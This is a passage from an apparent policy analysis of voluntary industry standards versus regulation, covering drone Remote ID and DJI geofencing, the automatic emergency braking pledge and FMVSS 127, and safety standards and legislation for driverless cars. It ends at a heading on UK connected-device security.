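The audit did not estimate how many pilots complied. The FAA had required pilots to comply from September 2023, but it acknowledged that this might be "difficult or impossible" for many of them and said it could overlook violations until March 2024. Manufacturers declare their own compliance to the FAA, and no outside body has to test each model first, so the declarations are limited evidence of how well the equipment works.

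Access has improved since then. By January 2026 the FAA had built an interface that lets authorised users retrieve registration records, and in March it showed police at a conference how to retrieve them with an app. GAO closed two of its four recommendations as a result. The recommendation that Homeland Security plan the rollout of its own app remained open, and the Justice Department had chosen not to join the FAA's interface.

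These failures had little to do with the ASTM standard. A police officer still would not have known whom to call if the message format had been stricter. This makes it harder to judge voluntary standards by their results, because a good technical standard may do little for safety if the government has not built the system needed to support it.

The fourth recommendation concerned network identification. After dropping it as a requirement, the FAA had hoped that companies would develop it voluntarily. Representatives of the commercial drone industry told GAO that companies were mostly unwilling to do so while the broadcast requirement remained. Carrying both systems would add weight, reduce the load a drone could carry and risk interference between the signals. A legal minimum can therefore use up the available money and weight, which discourages voluntary measures beyond it.

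### The European order of events

The European Union set out what drones had to transmit in two 2019 regulations, months before ASTM published F3411-19. The European aerospace standards body ASD-STAN then wrote the detailed standard, EN 4709-002, with a message format closely aligned with ASTM's. The transmission requirement took full effect in January 2024.

Europe therefore partly substitutes for the missing comparison, and the results are similar. European drones in the main regulated classes broadcast a serial number, the drone's position, height, course and speed, and the pilot's position or, if that is unavailable, the take-off point. They must also broadcast the operator's registration number, which the American rule does not require. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency told the FAA that EU law made broadcasting compulsory and network identification optional, so drones built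 for Europe might not comply with the proposed American rule. The final American rule moved closer to the European approach.

European law does not demand much more than the American standard on identification, which is some evidence that the American standard did not lock in a low level. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two sides watched each other and many of the same companies advised both. EU law does go further on a related matter by requiring many drones to have "geo-awareness", a function that holds data on restricted airspace and warns the pilot of a possible breach, but it does not require the drone to block the flight.

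### DJI's geofencing

From 2013, DJI built geofencing into its drones, using software that compares the drone's satellite position with a stored map of sensitive places. In the most restricted zones, such as the approaches to major airport runways, the motors would not start, and a drone arriving from outside stopped at the boundary. Pilots with official permission could apply to DJI to unlock these zones. In less sensitive zones, pilots with a verified account could unlock the area themselves. In other zones, pilots received only a warning.

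US law already restricted where pilots could fly, but it did not require manufacturers to enforce those restrictions, so DJI's practice exceeded its legal obligations. No committee had adopted the practice as a standard, and DJI could change it on its own with a software update.

In January 2025, DJI replaced its own geofencing map in the United States with FAA data and turned the former no-fly zones into "enhanced warning zones", where the pilot sees an alert and can dismiss it. DJI argued that regulators hold the operator responsible for a legal flight and that the authorities could now use Remote ID to enforce the rules. It also said the old system had delayed legitimate work, including rescue flights by public-safety agencies that had to wait for an area to be unlocked. DJI had made a similar change in much of Europe during 2024 and said it had seen no evidence of increased risk there.

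Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, replied that years of evidence showed that automatic geofencing contributed to aviation safety. He was especially concerned about pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. An experienced pilot checks the map before flying, but someone given a drone as a present may not know that the map exists. Four days before the announcement, a drone had hit an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires, which added to the criticism. The collision also exposed a limit of geofencing. The drone pilot's lawyers later said that he had relied on DJI's system and that it had failed.

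The new legal minimum may have led DJI to withdraw the stricter safeguard. DJI cited Remote ID as a reason, which is direct evidence, though companies tend to give their most respectable reasons. DJI also reduced its blocks to warnings first in Europe, where EU law required warnings, which supports the same explanation. The company had other motives. Processing requests to unlock areas cost money and annoyed customers, and some observers suspected that DJI was responding to efforts in Congress to restrict its products, which it denied.

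DJI also preferred to leave responsibility with pilots before the rule was issued. In its comments on the 2019 proposal, it objected to a requirement that drones be unable to take off when their Remote ID equipment fails. According to the FAA, DJI complained that this implied Americans could not be trusted to obey the law, and worried about legal liability if duties moved from pilots to manufacturers. DJI's own software was already blocking take-offs near airports at the time, so the company seems to have accepted such blocks as long as it controlled them.

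Most plausibly, Remote ID made it easier for DJI to defend withdrawing geofencing, and cost and customer complaints made the withdrawal attractive. But geofencing can prevent a careless flight, while Remote ID helps someone find the operator once the drone is in the air. DJI also left enforcement to the authorities only seven months after GAO had found that local police barely knew how to use Remote ID. The withdrawal's effect on safety is hard to measure because pilots who report a drone near their aircraft can seldom identify the make.

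Legislators could have prevented the withdrawal by requiring geofencing by law while DJI was still showing that it was feasible. That would have followed the optimistic hypothesis, but it would also have locked in known faults, including maps that could be out of date and delays for emergency crews. A narrower rule could have kept the blocks around major airports and given public agencies a standing exemption.

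### Flights beyond the pilot's sight

The next American rule would give industry standards a larger role. US pilots must normally keep their drones in sight, and companies need individual permission to fly them further. These approvals rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023, according to *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (McNabb, 2025), a summary of a government audit. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would make flights beyond the pilot's sight routine under general rules.

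Under the proposal, manufacturers would test their own drones and declare that the aircraft met a means of compliance accepted by the FAA, instead of having the agency certify each design in the traditional way. The FAA expected standards bodies to write most of these means of compliance. Companies supplying the data that keeps drones apart would need FAA certification, but could also rely on industry standards for the technical details.

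The structure resembles Remote ID, but a weak standard for detecting other aircraft would have worse consequences than a weak identification standard. It could cause a collision with a plane carrying passengers, rather than make a pilot harder to find. The technology is also less mature. In February 2026, GAO reported that the FAA wanted a new system for two-way communication between drones and other aircraft, and intended to write performance-based standards for industry to use in developing it. GAO found gaps in the FAA's planning for that work.

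The most disputed clause concerns who must give way. Crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically would in some circumstances have to yield to drones (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The proposal makes exceptions near airports, in the busier classes of controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comment on this question in January 2026. It has told GAO that the final rule will set out how to provide networked data on drones' locations, the issue it put aside in 2021.

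Congress set a deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final rule. It went to the White House for review on 10 July and was still there on 3 December, Ryan reported. If the FAA keeps the proposed structure, manufacturers will not be able to declare compliance until the agency has also accepted a standard. For Remote ID, that happened 19 months after the rule was published.

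## Automatic emergency braking: the 2016 pledge and the 2024 rule

In March 2016, 20 carmakers promised that nearly all their new vehicles in the United States would brake automatically when a crash was imminent. In 2024, a federal standard required the same technology with much better performance. Both specify how a car must perform at a given speed, so they can be compared in miles per hour, unlike the drone standards.

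Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses radar, cameras or lasers to detect vehicles ahead. Software estimates how quickly the gap is closing and, if a crash looks likely, warns the driver with a light, a sound or a vibration. If the driver does nothing, the system applies the brakes. Many cars also have dynamic brake support, which adds force when the driver brakes too gently. AEB is driver assistance because the driver remains in charge and the system acts only in an emergency. Self-driving systems do all the driving, and US regulators have covered them with separate voluntary guidance.

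### Terms of the commitment

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, already promoted warning systems through its public car ratings. In September 2015 it joined the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by car insurers, in challenging the industry to make AEB standard. Ten carmakers agreed that month. By March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the US market had agreed (IIHS, 2016).

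The carmakers settled the details in meetings with their trade associations, IIHS and the American and Canadian regulators. Consumer and safety groups had a separate meeting in late January 2016.

Unlike most commitments, the 2016 pledge had a test for compliance, borrowed from IIHS, in which cars were driven at a target on a track at 12 and 25 mph. A system passed if it cut the car's speed by at least 10 mph in one of the two runs, or by at least 5 mph in both. A car that slowed from 12 mph to 2 mph but did not brake at all in the faster run would have met the braking requirement. So would a car that slowed by only 5 mph in each run, hitting the target at 20 mph in the faster one. The terms did not mention pedestrians or darkness, and they left out dynamic brake support.

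Carmakers had until 1 September 2022 to fit the system to vehicles weighing up to 8,500 pounds when fully loaded, and until September 2025 for those up to 10,000 pounds, such as large pickups. "Virtually all" vehicles meant 95%. Carmakers faced no penalty for missing the target, but each had to report its progress every year.

NHTSA estimated that the commitment would make AEB standard three years sooner than a regulation could, since the agency did not expect to have a rule in force before 2025. IIHS calculated that earlier adoption would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries by 2025.

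### The refused petition

Two months before the announcement, Consumer Watchdog, the Center for Auto Safety and Public Citizen had petitioned NHTSA for a binding rule. They argued that the technology was mature and that nobody could enforce a promise. They also objected that the commitment omitted dynamic brake support and was less strict than the tests in NHTSA's ratings. When the agency did not answer, the groups sued. Center for Auto Safety's *Consumer Advocates Sue NHTSA for Ignoring Automatic Emergency Braking Petition* quotes Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, who said that voluntary standards "protect manufacturers, not consumers."

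NHTSA refused the petition on 18 January 2017, two days before a new administration took office. This was forbearance, and most of the eight reasons the agency gave in the Federal Register (2017) relied at least in part on the commitment. NHTSA expected the commitment, together with its own ratings and those of IIHS and Consumer Reports, to bring benefits "substantially similar" to those of the requested rule. For the same reason, it saw no market failure that would justify regulation. It also repeated the three-year estimate and the figure of 28,000 crashes.

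NHTSA had other reasons for not writing a standard yet. It wanted to spend its time on rules for heavy trucks and for communication between vehicles, and it worried that an early standard would hold back software that was still improving quickly. It also gave more prominence to its ratings programme than to the commitment. But the ratings were voluntary too, and without the commitment NHTSA would have had little basis for saying that AEB would soon be on substantially all new cars.

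Regulation might have been as fast as the voluntary pledge. According to Streetsblog USA's *Feds Propose Automatic Braking Rule But It's Not Strong Enough, Advocates Warn* (2023), a European law made AEB standard in 2022, the same year as the main American deadline. That does not prove that NHTSA could have moved as fast starting from scratch in 2016.

### Adoption and the effect on crashes

Carmakers kept their promise, although the petitioners had feared they would break it because it was unenforceable. About 90% of the light vehicles built in 2022 had AEB, and all 20 companies met the target for lighter vehicles. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that Stellantis was the last of the five companies selling heavier models in the United States to meet the second target. It fitted AEB to all such vehicles built in the year to August 2026. The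 commitment required AEB on only 95% of a company's whole range, so a company could have left many of its large pickups without it.

In 2016 IIHS expected systems that met the commitment to prevent 40% of rear-end crashes. It later estimated that AEB reduced front-to-rear crashes by 50%, and that systems that also detect people reduced pedestrian crashes by 25% to 27%, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The commitment can't explain all of these reductions, because many of the systems on the road were better than it required and it did not cover pedestrians.

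Carmakers went beyond the weak standard in the 2016 pledge, largely because other organisations kept testing their cars. IIHS began rating pedestrian detection in 2019, later added night tests, and in 2024 replaced its original track test with one run at higher speeds that also uses a motorcycle and a lorry trailer as targets.

However, only about 65% of new vehicles in model year 2022 met the AEB tests in NHTSA's ratings, so roughly a quarter of new vehicles seem to have had a system that satisfied the commitment but not the ratings. Electronic stability control and reversing cameras had likewise reached only about 70% of vehicles while NHTSA promoted them through ratings alone. NHTSA was also unsure that buyers would reward carmakers for protecting pedestrians.

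### The 2024 standard

In November 2021, Congress ordered NHTSA to require AEB, before the agency had proposed a rule. NHTSA published a proposal in June 2023 and the final standard, FMVSS 127, in May 2024.

| Subject | 2016 commitment | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Test speeds towards another vehicle | 12 and 25 mph | Up to 50 mph if the driver does not brake, and up to 62 mph if the driver does |
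| Result required | Lose 10 mph in one test or 5 mph in both | No contact |
| Speeds at which the system must work on the road | None stated | Up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians |
| Pedestrians | Not covered | No contact with a test dummy crossing the road, walking along it or standing in it |
| Darkness | Not covered | Pedestrian tests in daylight and in the dark |
| Vehicles covered | 95% of each company's vehicles up to 10,000 pounds | All new vehicles up to 10,000 pounds |
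| Main deadline | September 2022, or September 2025 for heavier vehicles | September 2029, with a proposed move to September 2031 |

The gap between the pledge and the rule is larger than it looks from the speeds alone, because a moving car's energy rises with the square of its speed. A car that brakes from 50 mph to a stop loses more than six times as much energy as one that slows from 25 to 15 mph. FMVSS 127 also requires a warning when the system malfunctions, tests for braking when nothing is in the way, and generally forbids a switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off. It has no test for cyclists, which cycling groups criticised.

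NHTSA justified the higher level by noting that most deaths and injuries happen at speeds above 25 mph, beyond the range of the commitment. In 2019, a car or light truck was the striking vehicle in 1,798 fatal rear-end crashes, only 16 of which were on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less. Drivers killed 6,272 pedestrians that year, up from 4,302 in 2010, and 77% of pedestrian deaths occur in the dark. In 2017 the agency had expected voluntary measures to do about as much good as a rule, but it now wrote that such measures should "supplement rather than substitute for" its standards.

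NHTSA estimated that the new standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year. It compared these benefits with the cost of equipping one year's new vehicles, about $354 million, so the figures represent what those vehicles would prevent over their lifetimes. The cost is low because NHTSA expected most cars to need only better software, and about 5% to need a second radar sensor. Years of voluntary adoption had helped to put the other sensors in place, so the early commitment made the later law cheaper, as the optimistic hypothesis predicts.

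### How close existing cars came

Carmakers disputed that estimate, arguing that most vehicles would need more than new software. The evidence on how cars performed was mixed. NHTSA reported that many 2019 and 2020 models repeatedly avoided both a lead vehicle and a pedestrian dummy, even at speeds above those in its existing tests. Those tests were much easier than the new standard, though. In November 2026 the agency said that 2025 models had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. It gave no pass rate, but the finding suggests that many cars on sale still fell well short of the standard.

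Most manufacturers supported AEB in principle but objected to the ban on any contact. They said a system that must never touch the target has to brake earlier and more readily, so it would sometimes brake hard for no reason and put the car at risk of being hit from behind. They preferred a mixed rule that would allow a slow impact in the fastest tests. Many also wanted NHTSA to follow the United Nations regulation on AEB more closely. Suppliers were divided. ZF and Aptiv considered the requirement impracticable, while Luminar and Adasky, which make advanced sensors and could expect to sell more of them under a strict rule, thought existing technology could meet it.

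Several manufacturers and the industry's trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, petitioned NHTSA in June 2024 to reconsider the rule. The agency made limited changes that November, which the association's president called "a disastrous decision". The association sued on 17 January 2025, three days before another change of administration. The court put the case on hold that February at the government's request, and it had not resumed by April 2026 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026).

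On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to postpone the main deadline by two years, to September 2031. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, says in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Manufacturers had asked in 2023 for a delay of up to eight years, and the proposal would give them more than seven years from the rule's publication. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency completes the change. NHTSA is also asking for evidence on whether the standard is practicable and how often cars brake needlessly, so the ban on contact may also be open to revision.

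NHTSA estimated in 2024 that two years' worth of vehicles built to the standard would save 724 lives. Fewer lives would be lost to the delay if carmakers improve their systems before the deadline, or if the technology performs less well than NHTSA assumed. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and pointed out that the Transportation Department is speeding up deployment of self-driving cars, which also depend on automatic braking (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

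### Early adoption weighed against a later rule

The published estimates are not directly comparable because IIHS counted injuries avoided by 2025, while NHTSA counted everything that one year's vehicles would prevent over their lifetimes. A rough calculation can convert the IIHS estimate to a lifetime basis.

Suppose NHTSA was right in 2016 that the commitment would bring basic AEB three years sooner than a rule, and a rule begun then would have taken effect in 2025. The strict requirement, due in 2029, would then arrive four years later than it might have. Rear-end crashes caused by light vehicles injured about 574,000 people in 2019. Assume that basic AEB prevents 40% of such injuries, and that 30% of new cars would have lacked it without the commitment, since ratings had brought earlier technologies to 70% of new cars. The commitment would then prevent 574,000 × 0.4 × 0.3, or about 69,000,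 injuries over the lifetimes of one year's new cars.

| | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented by having basic AEB three years earlier | About 207,000 | Up to 650 |
| Not prevented because FMVSS 127 came four years later | About 97,000 | About 1,450 |

Under these assumptions, the commitment prevented more injuries than the delay allowed, but fewer deaths. The injury result holds if at least 14% of new cars had AEB because of the commitment. The estimate of 650 deaths prevented is probably too high, because it assumes that basic systems prevent fatal crashes as often as minor ones, although fatal crashes tend to happen at higher speeds.

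The estimate of 1,450 deaths is probably too high as well. It assumes that a rule in 2025 would have been as strict as the one NHTSA wrote in 2024, when the technology was, in the agency's words, "significantly more mature". A rule less than half as effective would have saved no more lives than the upper estimate for the commitment. The administration that took office in 2017 might also have abandoned a rulemaking it inherited.

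NHTSA could have pursued both the commitment and a rule, although the calculation treats them as alternatives, as the agency did when it refused the petition. In March 2016 the agency said it would continue its regulatory work on AEB while it tracked the industry's progress. It could have accepted the carmakers' promise for low-speed braking and started at once on a rule for higher speeds and pedestrians, which the promise did not cover. Most of the lost time came from NHTSA's decision to wait, for which the commitment provided a respectable reason.

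## Driverless cars: voluntary safety reports and private standards

NHTSA eventually wrote a rule for automatic braking, but it has never set a minimum for how well a driverless car must drive. Waymo and other companies carry paying passengers in cars with no human driver. Federal standards cover those cars' brakes, lights and airbags, but manufacturers do not have to pass a federal test of whether the software stops for a school bus. Since 2016 the US government has relied mainly on investigations, recalls and voluntary safety reports, while standards bodies have written documents on how to design and assess automated driving.

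### The safety self-assessments

In September 2016 the Department of Transportation asked developers to send NHTSA a letter on how they handled 15 safety topics, and said it might later make the letters compulsory. A year later, under a new administration, it cut the list to 12 topics, dropping privacy and ethics among others, and encouraged companies to publish a "voluntary safety self-assessment". The remaining topics included how a car detects objects, where and when it can drive, and what it does when something fails. Companies could choose their own format. NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* lists public trust and the "self-establishment of industry safety norms" among the aims.

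At first only Waymo published a report, which Consumer Watchdog's *Companies' Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments* compared to a marketing brochure. Honda told Consumer Watchdog that it had no plan to submit one soon. By November 2019, 16 companies had filed reports, while 62 held permits to test in California, Krisher reported for the Associated Press. The following year, 23 of California's 66 permit holders had filed. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) counted 33 companies that had ever filed and 24 reports that were still public. The active list in NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* index still includes Apple, which abandoned its car project in 2024, but not Tesla, which is preparing a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals.

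The reports also varied in quality. An investigator at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, found some "quite detailed and technical" and called others "marketing brochures", according to FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*. NHTSA's guidance gave companies no measures for judging whether they had met its safety goals, and the agency did not evaluate the reports, so detailed reports had the same official standing as promotional ones.

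NHTSA began replacing its technical advice only in July 2026, almost nine years after publishing it. In a speech to engineers that month, *SAE ATS Keynote*, NHTSA's administrator, Morrison, acknowledged that the technology had "changed dramatically" since 2017. Supporters of voluntary guidance had argued that it could keep pace with the technology. In 2018 the Mercatus Center's *'Soft Law' Is Eating the World* described formal lawmaking as slow and "somewhat broken", and praised guidance because officials could adapt it quickly.

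### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its experimental driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed the software to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk. The employee who was supposed to take over was looking at a phone, and Uber had set the Volvo's own automatic braking to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving.

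Uber published its first self-assessment eight months after the crash. A voluntary report would not have prevented it, but a regulator who had to review Uber's plans might have asked how the system handled people crossing mid-block, or how the company kept its test drivers alert.

The NTSB recommended that NHTSA do that sort of review by requiring every company testing on public roads to submit a self-assessment, then evaluating whether the company's plans included adequate safeguards. The NTSB can't compel NHTSA to act. In its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), it was still asking for action on its recommendations about automated vehicles, and in 2026 the self-assessments remained voluntary. Uber did more in response than NHTSA, expanding its safety report in August 2020 (Laing 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*).

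The self-assessments are weak evidence of lock-in. NHTSA had cited the braking pledge as a reason not to regulate, but it did not cite the self-assessments that way. Instead, it argued in 2020 that a performance standard for driverless cars might be premature because nobody yet knew enough to write a good one. That was more reasonable, but the agency could have required companies to submit safety plans without first deciding how well a car should drive.

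### What the private standards leave open

Engineers and lawmakers describe automated cars using terms from SAE International, the standards body formerly called the Society of Automotive Engineers. Its document J3016 sorts automation into six levels according to how the person and the car divide the work. A Level 0 car may warn the driver or brake briefly in an emergency. A Level 1 car can steer or control its speed, and a Level 2 car can do both while the driver keeps watching the road. A Level 3 car drives itself in limited conditions but may signal the driver to take over. Robotaxis are Level 4 and need no human driver within their operating limits. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere, but no company sells one.

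A higher automation level does not mean a safer car. Marchant (2025) notes in *Swords and Shields* that SAE intends J3016 to be "descriptive and informative rather than normative". But the labels gain legal force once regulators use them, and the level depends on how the manufacturer intends people to use the system. Tesla told California officials in 2020 that its "Full Self-Driving" software was Level 2, which kept it outside the state's permit rules for autonomous cars.

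ISO 26262, an international standard first published in 2011, deals with electronic faults. Engineers list the ways a system could fail and rate each hazard by how severe the injuries would likely be, how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, and how easily the driver could regain control. A higher rating requires more rigorous design and testing. The committee wrote this scheme for cars with human drivers, so engineers have to adapt the rating of driver control for driverless cars.

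A driverless car can also kill someone when every component works as designed. In Tempe, the sensors detected the pedestrian but the software misinterpreted her. ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality", covers this kind of danger. A company following the standard looks for situations that its sensors or software might misread, improves the design or restricts where the car can drive, and then tests how much risk remains. The company sets its own criteria for how much is acceptable.

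In 2020, Underwriters Laboratories, which also wrote the guard standard for table saws, published UL 4600, a standard for bringing such evidence together. It requires a safety case, a written argument in which evidence supports specific claims. For example, a company might claim that its car will avoid a person who crosses an unlit road. It would argue that the sensors can detect the person early enough for the car to stop, and support this with track tests and simulations. UL 4600 lists the topics a safety case must cover and gives criteria for an independent assessment. But it does not prescribe an engineering method or a maximum crash rate, so two companies could both comply while accepting very different levels of risk.

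Deaths are too rare to provide a simple pass mark. American roads see about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. If a fleet has had no deaths after *n* miles, it can show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below *r* only when

*n* ≥ −ln(0.05) / *r*

If *r* is 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death. No company could drive that far before launch, and a major software update might make the earlier miles less relevant.

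Injuries are more common, so they are easier to measure. Marchant cites a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo which found that over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human-driven vehicles. The study covered one company in a few cities, but it shows that a driverless fleet can be much safer than human drivers without a federal performance standard. It also suggests that a standard could set a limit on injuries for cars already in service. SAE has been developing common measures of driving performance, but it planned to let regulators and the market decide what score is acceptable.

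Manufacturers' experts helped write the private safety standards for autonomous vehicles, but Marchant found in 2025 that no manufacturer had publicly committed to conform to any of them. Some may have followed the standards internally, but outsiders couldn't check because no third-party certification existed.

### American law since 2021

In 2021, NHTSA imposed its first industry-wide reporting duty, ordering companies to report crashes in which an automated system had been in use within the previous 30 seconds. The order uses SAE's categories, covering Level 2 systems and more advanced ones, but it took nothing from the engineering standards. NHTSA amended it later in 2021 and again in 2023 and 2025. The 2025 version kept the duty but gave companies more time to report some crashes and changed which ones they must report. These reports have an advantage over the self-assessments because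 they are mandatory and describe what happened on the road.

A rule on driving performance is harder to write because US law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective. Courts have interpreted this to mean that a test must be repeatable and give manufacturers fair notice of what they must achieve. A safety case requires someone to judge whether an argument is convincing, so NHTSA can't easily turn UL 4600 into an ordinary vehicle standard. Marchant doubts that fixed tests would help much either, since companies could design cars that pass them but still fail in unexpected situations.

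NHTSA nevertheless plans to write such tests. Before the current presidential term ends, it wants to define "behavioral competencies" for automated cars and a way to measure each one, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Waymo had already recalled thousands of cars after some drove through construction zones at speed, and its vehicles had repeatedly failed to stop for school buses. A regulator can reproduce these recurring situations on a test track, so Marchant's objection applies less to them than to rare surprises.

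A standards body will help write the first draft of these tests. In July 2026 NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million consortium with an SAE affiliate, which should produce competency standards within its first year. Morrison hopes they will "inform and accelerate" a federal standard. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety replied that the consortium must not substitute for binding rules. The arrangement is better than the one for automatic braking, because NHTSA is planning its rule while the standard is still being drafted. But companies will help choose the tests they later have to pass, and if the rulemaking stalls, the consortium's standards may be the only national benchmark.

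In its national strategy of September 2026, the Department of Transportation confirmed the plan for performance standards. According to Fischer's *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (2026), the strategy replaces the policy statements the department has issued since 2016 and creates no binding obligations.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would require a company to have a safety case before selling an automated driving system. The bill defines a safety case as claims "supported by arguments and evidence", much as UL 4600 does. It lists competencies, such as responding to pedestrians and emergency vehicles, but sets no scores for them. The company would apply its own acceptance criteria and give the safety case to NHTSA on request. States could not ban a vehicle whose maker had prepared a safety case.

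The bill also copies SAE's level definitions from the April 2021 edition of J3016. If SAE revised them, the transport secretary would have 120 days to decide whether to adopt the new wording. The bill has no similar process for tightening the manufacturer's acceptance criteria, although NHTSA could write further standards on the competencies.

The SELF DRIVE Act would replace the crash-reporting order with a national database of crashes involving automated driving systems. Companies would also report the miles their cars drive each quarter, at least for the first five years, so researchers could calculate crash rates. Brooks (2026), representing the Center for Auto Safety, told a House hearing that the group had "grave concerns" about the bill's expansion of federal authority. A House panel approved the bill 12 to 11 in February 2026, but the House transport committee left it out of its main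 transport package that spring. The package does include a manufacturer-led safety case for automated trucks. The Eno Center thought the bill was unlikely to pass in the current Congress.

### Britain and the United Nations

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is a higher bar than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or texting. The phrase closely follows the test for careless driving in existing British law and did not come from a standards body. The Act also uses its own definition of self-driving instead of SAE's levels. A car qualifies if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling it or watching the road in case they need to intervene.

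Officials still have to decide how to measure the benchmark, including which human drivers to use for comparison and how much evidence to require for a new model. They may turn to private standards for methods. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

A United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The regulation requires a safety case and a safety management system (the procedures a company uses to find and control risks throughout its work), according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). These requirements resemble UL 4600, but the UN didn't necessarily copy it, because the nuclear and offshore oil industries used safety cases decades earlier. Under the UN system, a government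 authority approves a type of vehicle before sale, while American manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

The regulation is not yet in force. It will take effect unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying treaty object within six months of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). The United States takes part in the forum but does not belong to that treaty. Morrison called the UN framework "not nearly robust enough for US regulations" because it lacks objective tests.

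| Law or proposal | Taken from private standards | Who decides whether the car is safe enough | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash-reporting order | SAE's categories of automation | NHTSA, after problems appear on the road | In force since 2021 |
| Planned US competency standard | Tests from a consortium with an SAE affiliate | NHTSA sets the tests and manufacturers certify their own cars | In preparation |
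| SELF DRIVE Act | SAE's levels, and a safety case like UL 4600's | The manufacturer, whose file NHTSA can request | Not passed |
| British Act of 2024 | Neither the levels nor the benchmark | The government, before it authorises a vehicle | Passed, with full operation planned for 2027 |
| UN regulation | A safety case like UL 4600's | A national authority, before sale | Objection period ends in January 2027 |

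None of these laws took a low safety level from a private standard, because the standards do not set any safety level. The danger in the American bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, is that Congress would write that omission into law. A safety case can be a demanding requirement when an independent official can reject it, as in the UN system. Under the American bill, the company that wants to sell the car would decide whether its own safety case was good enough, and states would lose the power to keep the car off the market.

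### Liability as a substitute for regulation

Marchant, a law professor who also chairs a standards committee on AI governance, argues in the *Journal of Tort Law* that courts could give the private standards legal weight. After a crash, a judge or jury has to decide whether the manufacturer designed the car reasonably. Few judges or jurors can evaluate driving software, so a standard written by experts gives them something to compare the design with. Marchant wants compliance to be a "partial shield" for the manufacturer and non-compliance a "partial sword" for the injured person.

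Most American courts already allow this kind of evidence. In one New Jersey case, the court held that a staircase's failure to meet an ASTM standard was enough evidence of a defect for the claim to go to a jury. Complying with a standard protects a manufacturer most against punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation when a company has acted recklessly. Marchant thinks manufacturers fear these awards enough to commit to the standards in return for some protection, and urges state legislatures to write this role for standards into law.

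Industry experts dominate many standards committees, so a court might accept a weak standard as reasonable care. Marchant concedes the risk of bias but argues that most of these experts want to improve safety and that the committees admit outsiders. Courts can also reject a weak standard, because compliance is usually only evidence of reasonable care, as in the tugboat case of 1932. The injured person's lawyer can argue that the standard is too weak. Courts have allowed punitive damages against companies that met industry standards but resisted a safer design to save money or failed to warn of a danger they knew remained.

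These safeguards work better for a ladder than for a driverless car. If a ladder standard requires too little strength, an engineer can test a stronger ladder and tell the jury what it would have cost. A manufacturer that follows UL 4600 has shown that it prepared a structured safety argument, using a level of risk it chose itself, but the jury may hear only that the company met the national safety standard. If legislatures gave compliance extra weight, committee members would also have a new reason to keep the standard vague, because plaintiffs can accuse their employers of breaking any precise requirement.

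The incentive may be weaker than Marchant expects, too. Lawyers could already use these standards in court, yet no manufacturer had publicly committed to them. A public commitment carries legal risk, because a company that promises to follow UL 4600 and then falls short makes a plaintiff's case easier. Many disputes also end before a court can address standards, as when Uber settled with the Tempe victim's family within two weeks of the crash.

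Pennsylvania has largely removed this protection. In 2023 its supreme court ruled that a manufacturer cannot use compliance with industry standards as a defence in strict-liability cases, which concern whether the product was defective rather than whether the company was careful. The ruling stops companies from using a low standard to defend a dangerous product, but it also removes the reward for compliance that Marchant is counting on. A narrower protection could keep that reward by covering only companies that met a measurable level of safety and had an outside assessor confirm it. No current private standard for driverless cars requires both, though the competency tests that NHTSA and SAE are developing might eventually provide the measurable level.

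## Connected home devices in Britain: thirteen guidelines and three legal duties

British rules on connected home devices began in 2018, when the government published a voluntary code of thirteen security guidelines for makers of products such as smart speakers, baby monitors and door locks. Since April 2024, the law has required parts of three of the guidelines, much less than the code recommended.

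### Default passwords and the Mirai attacks

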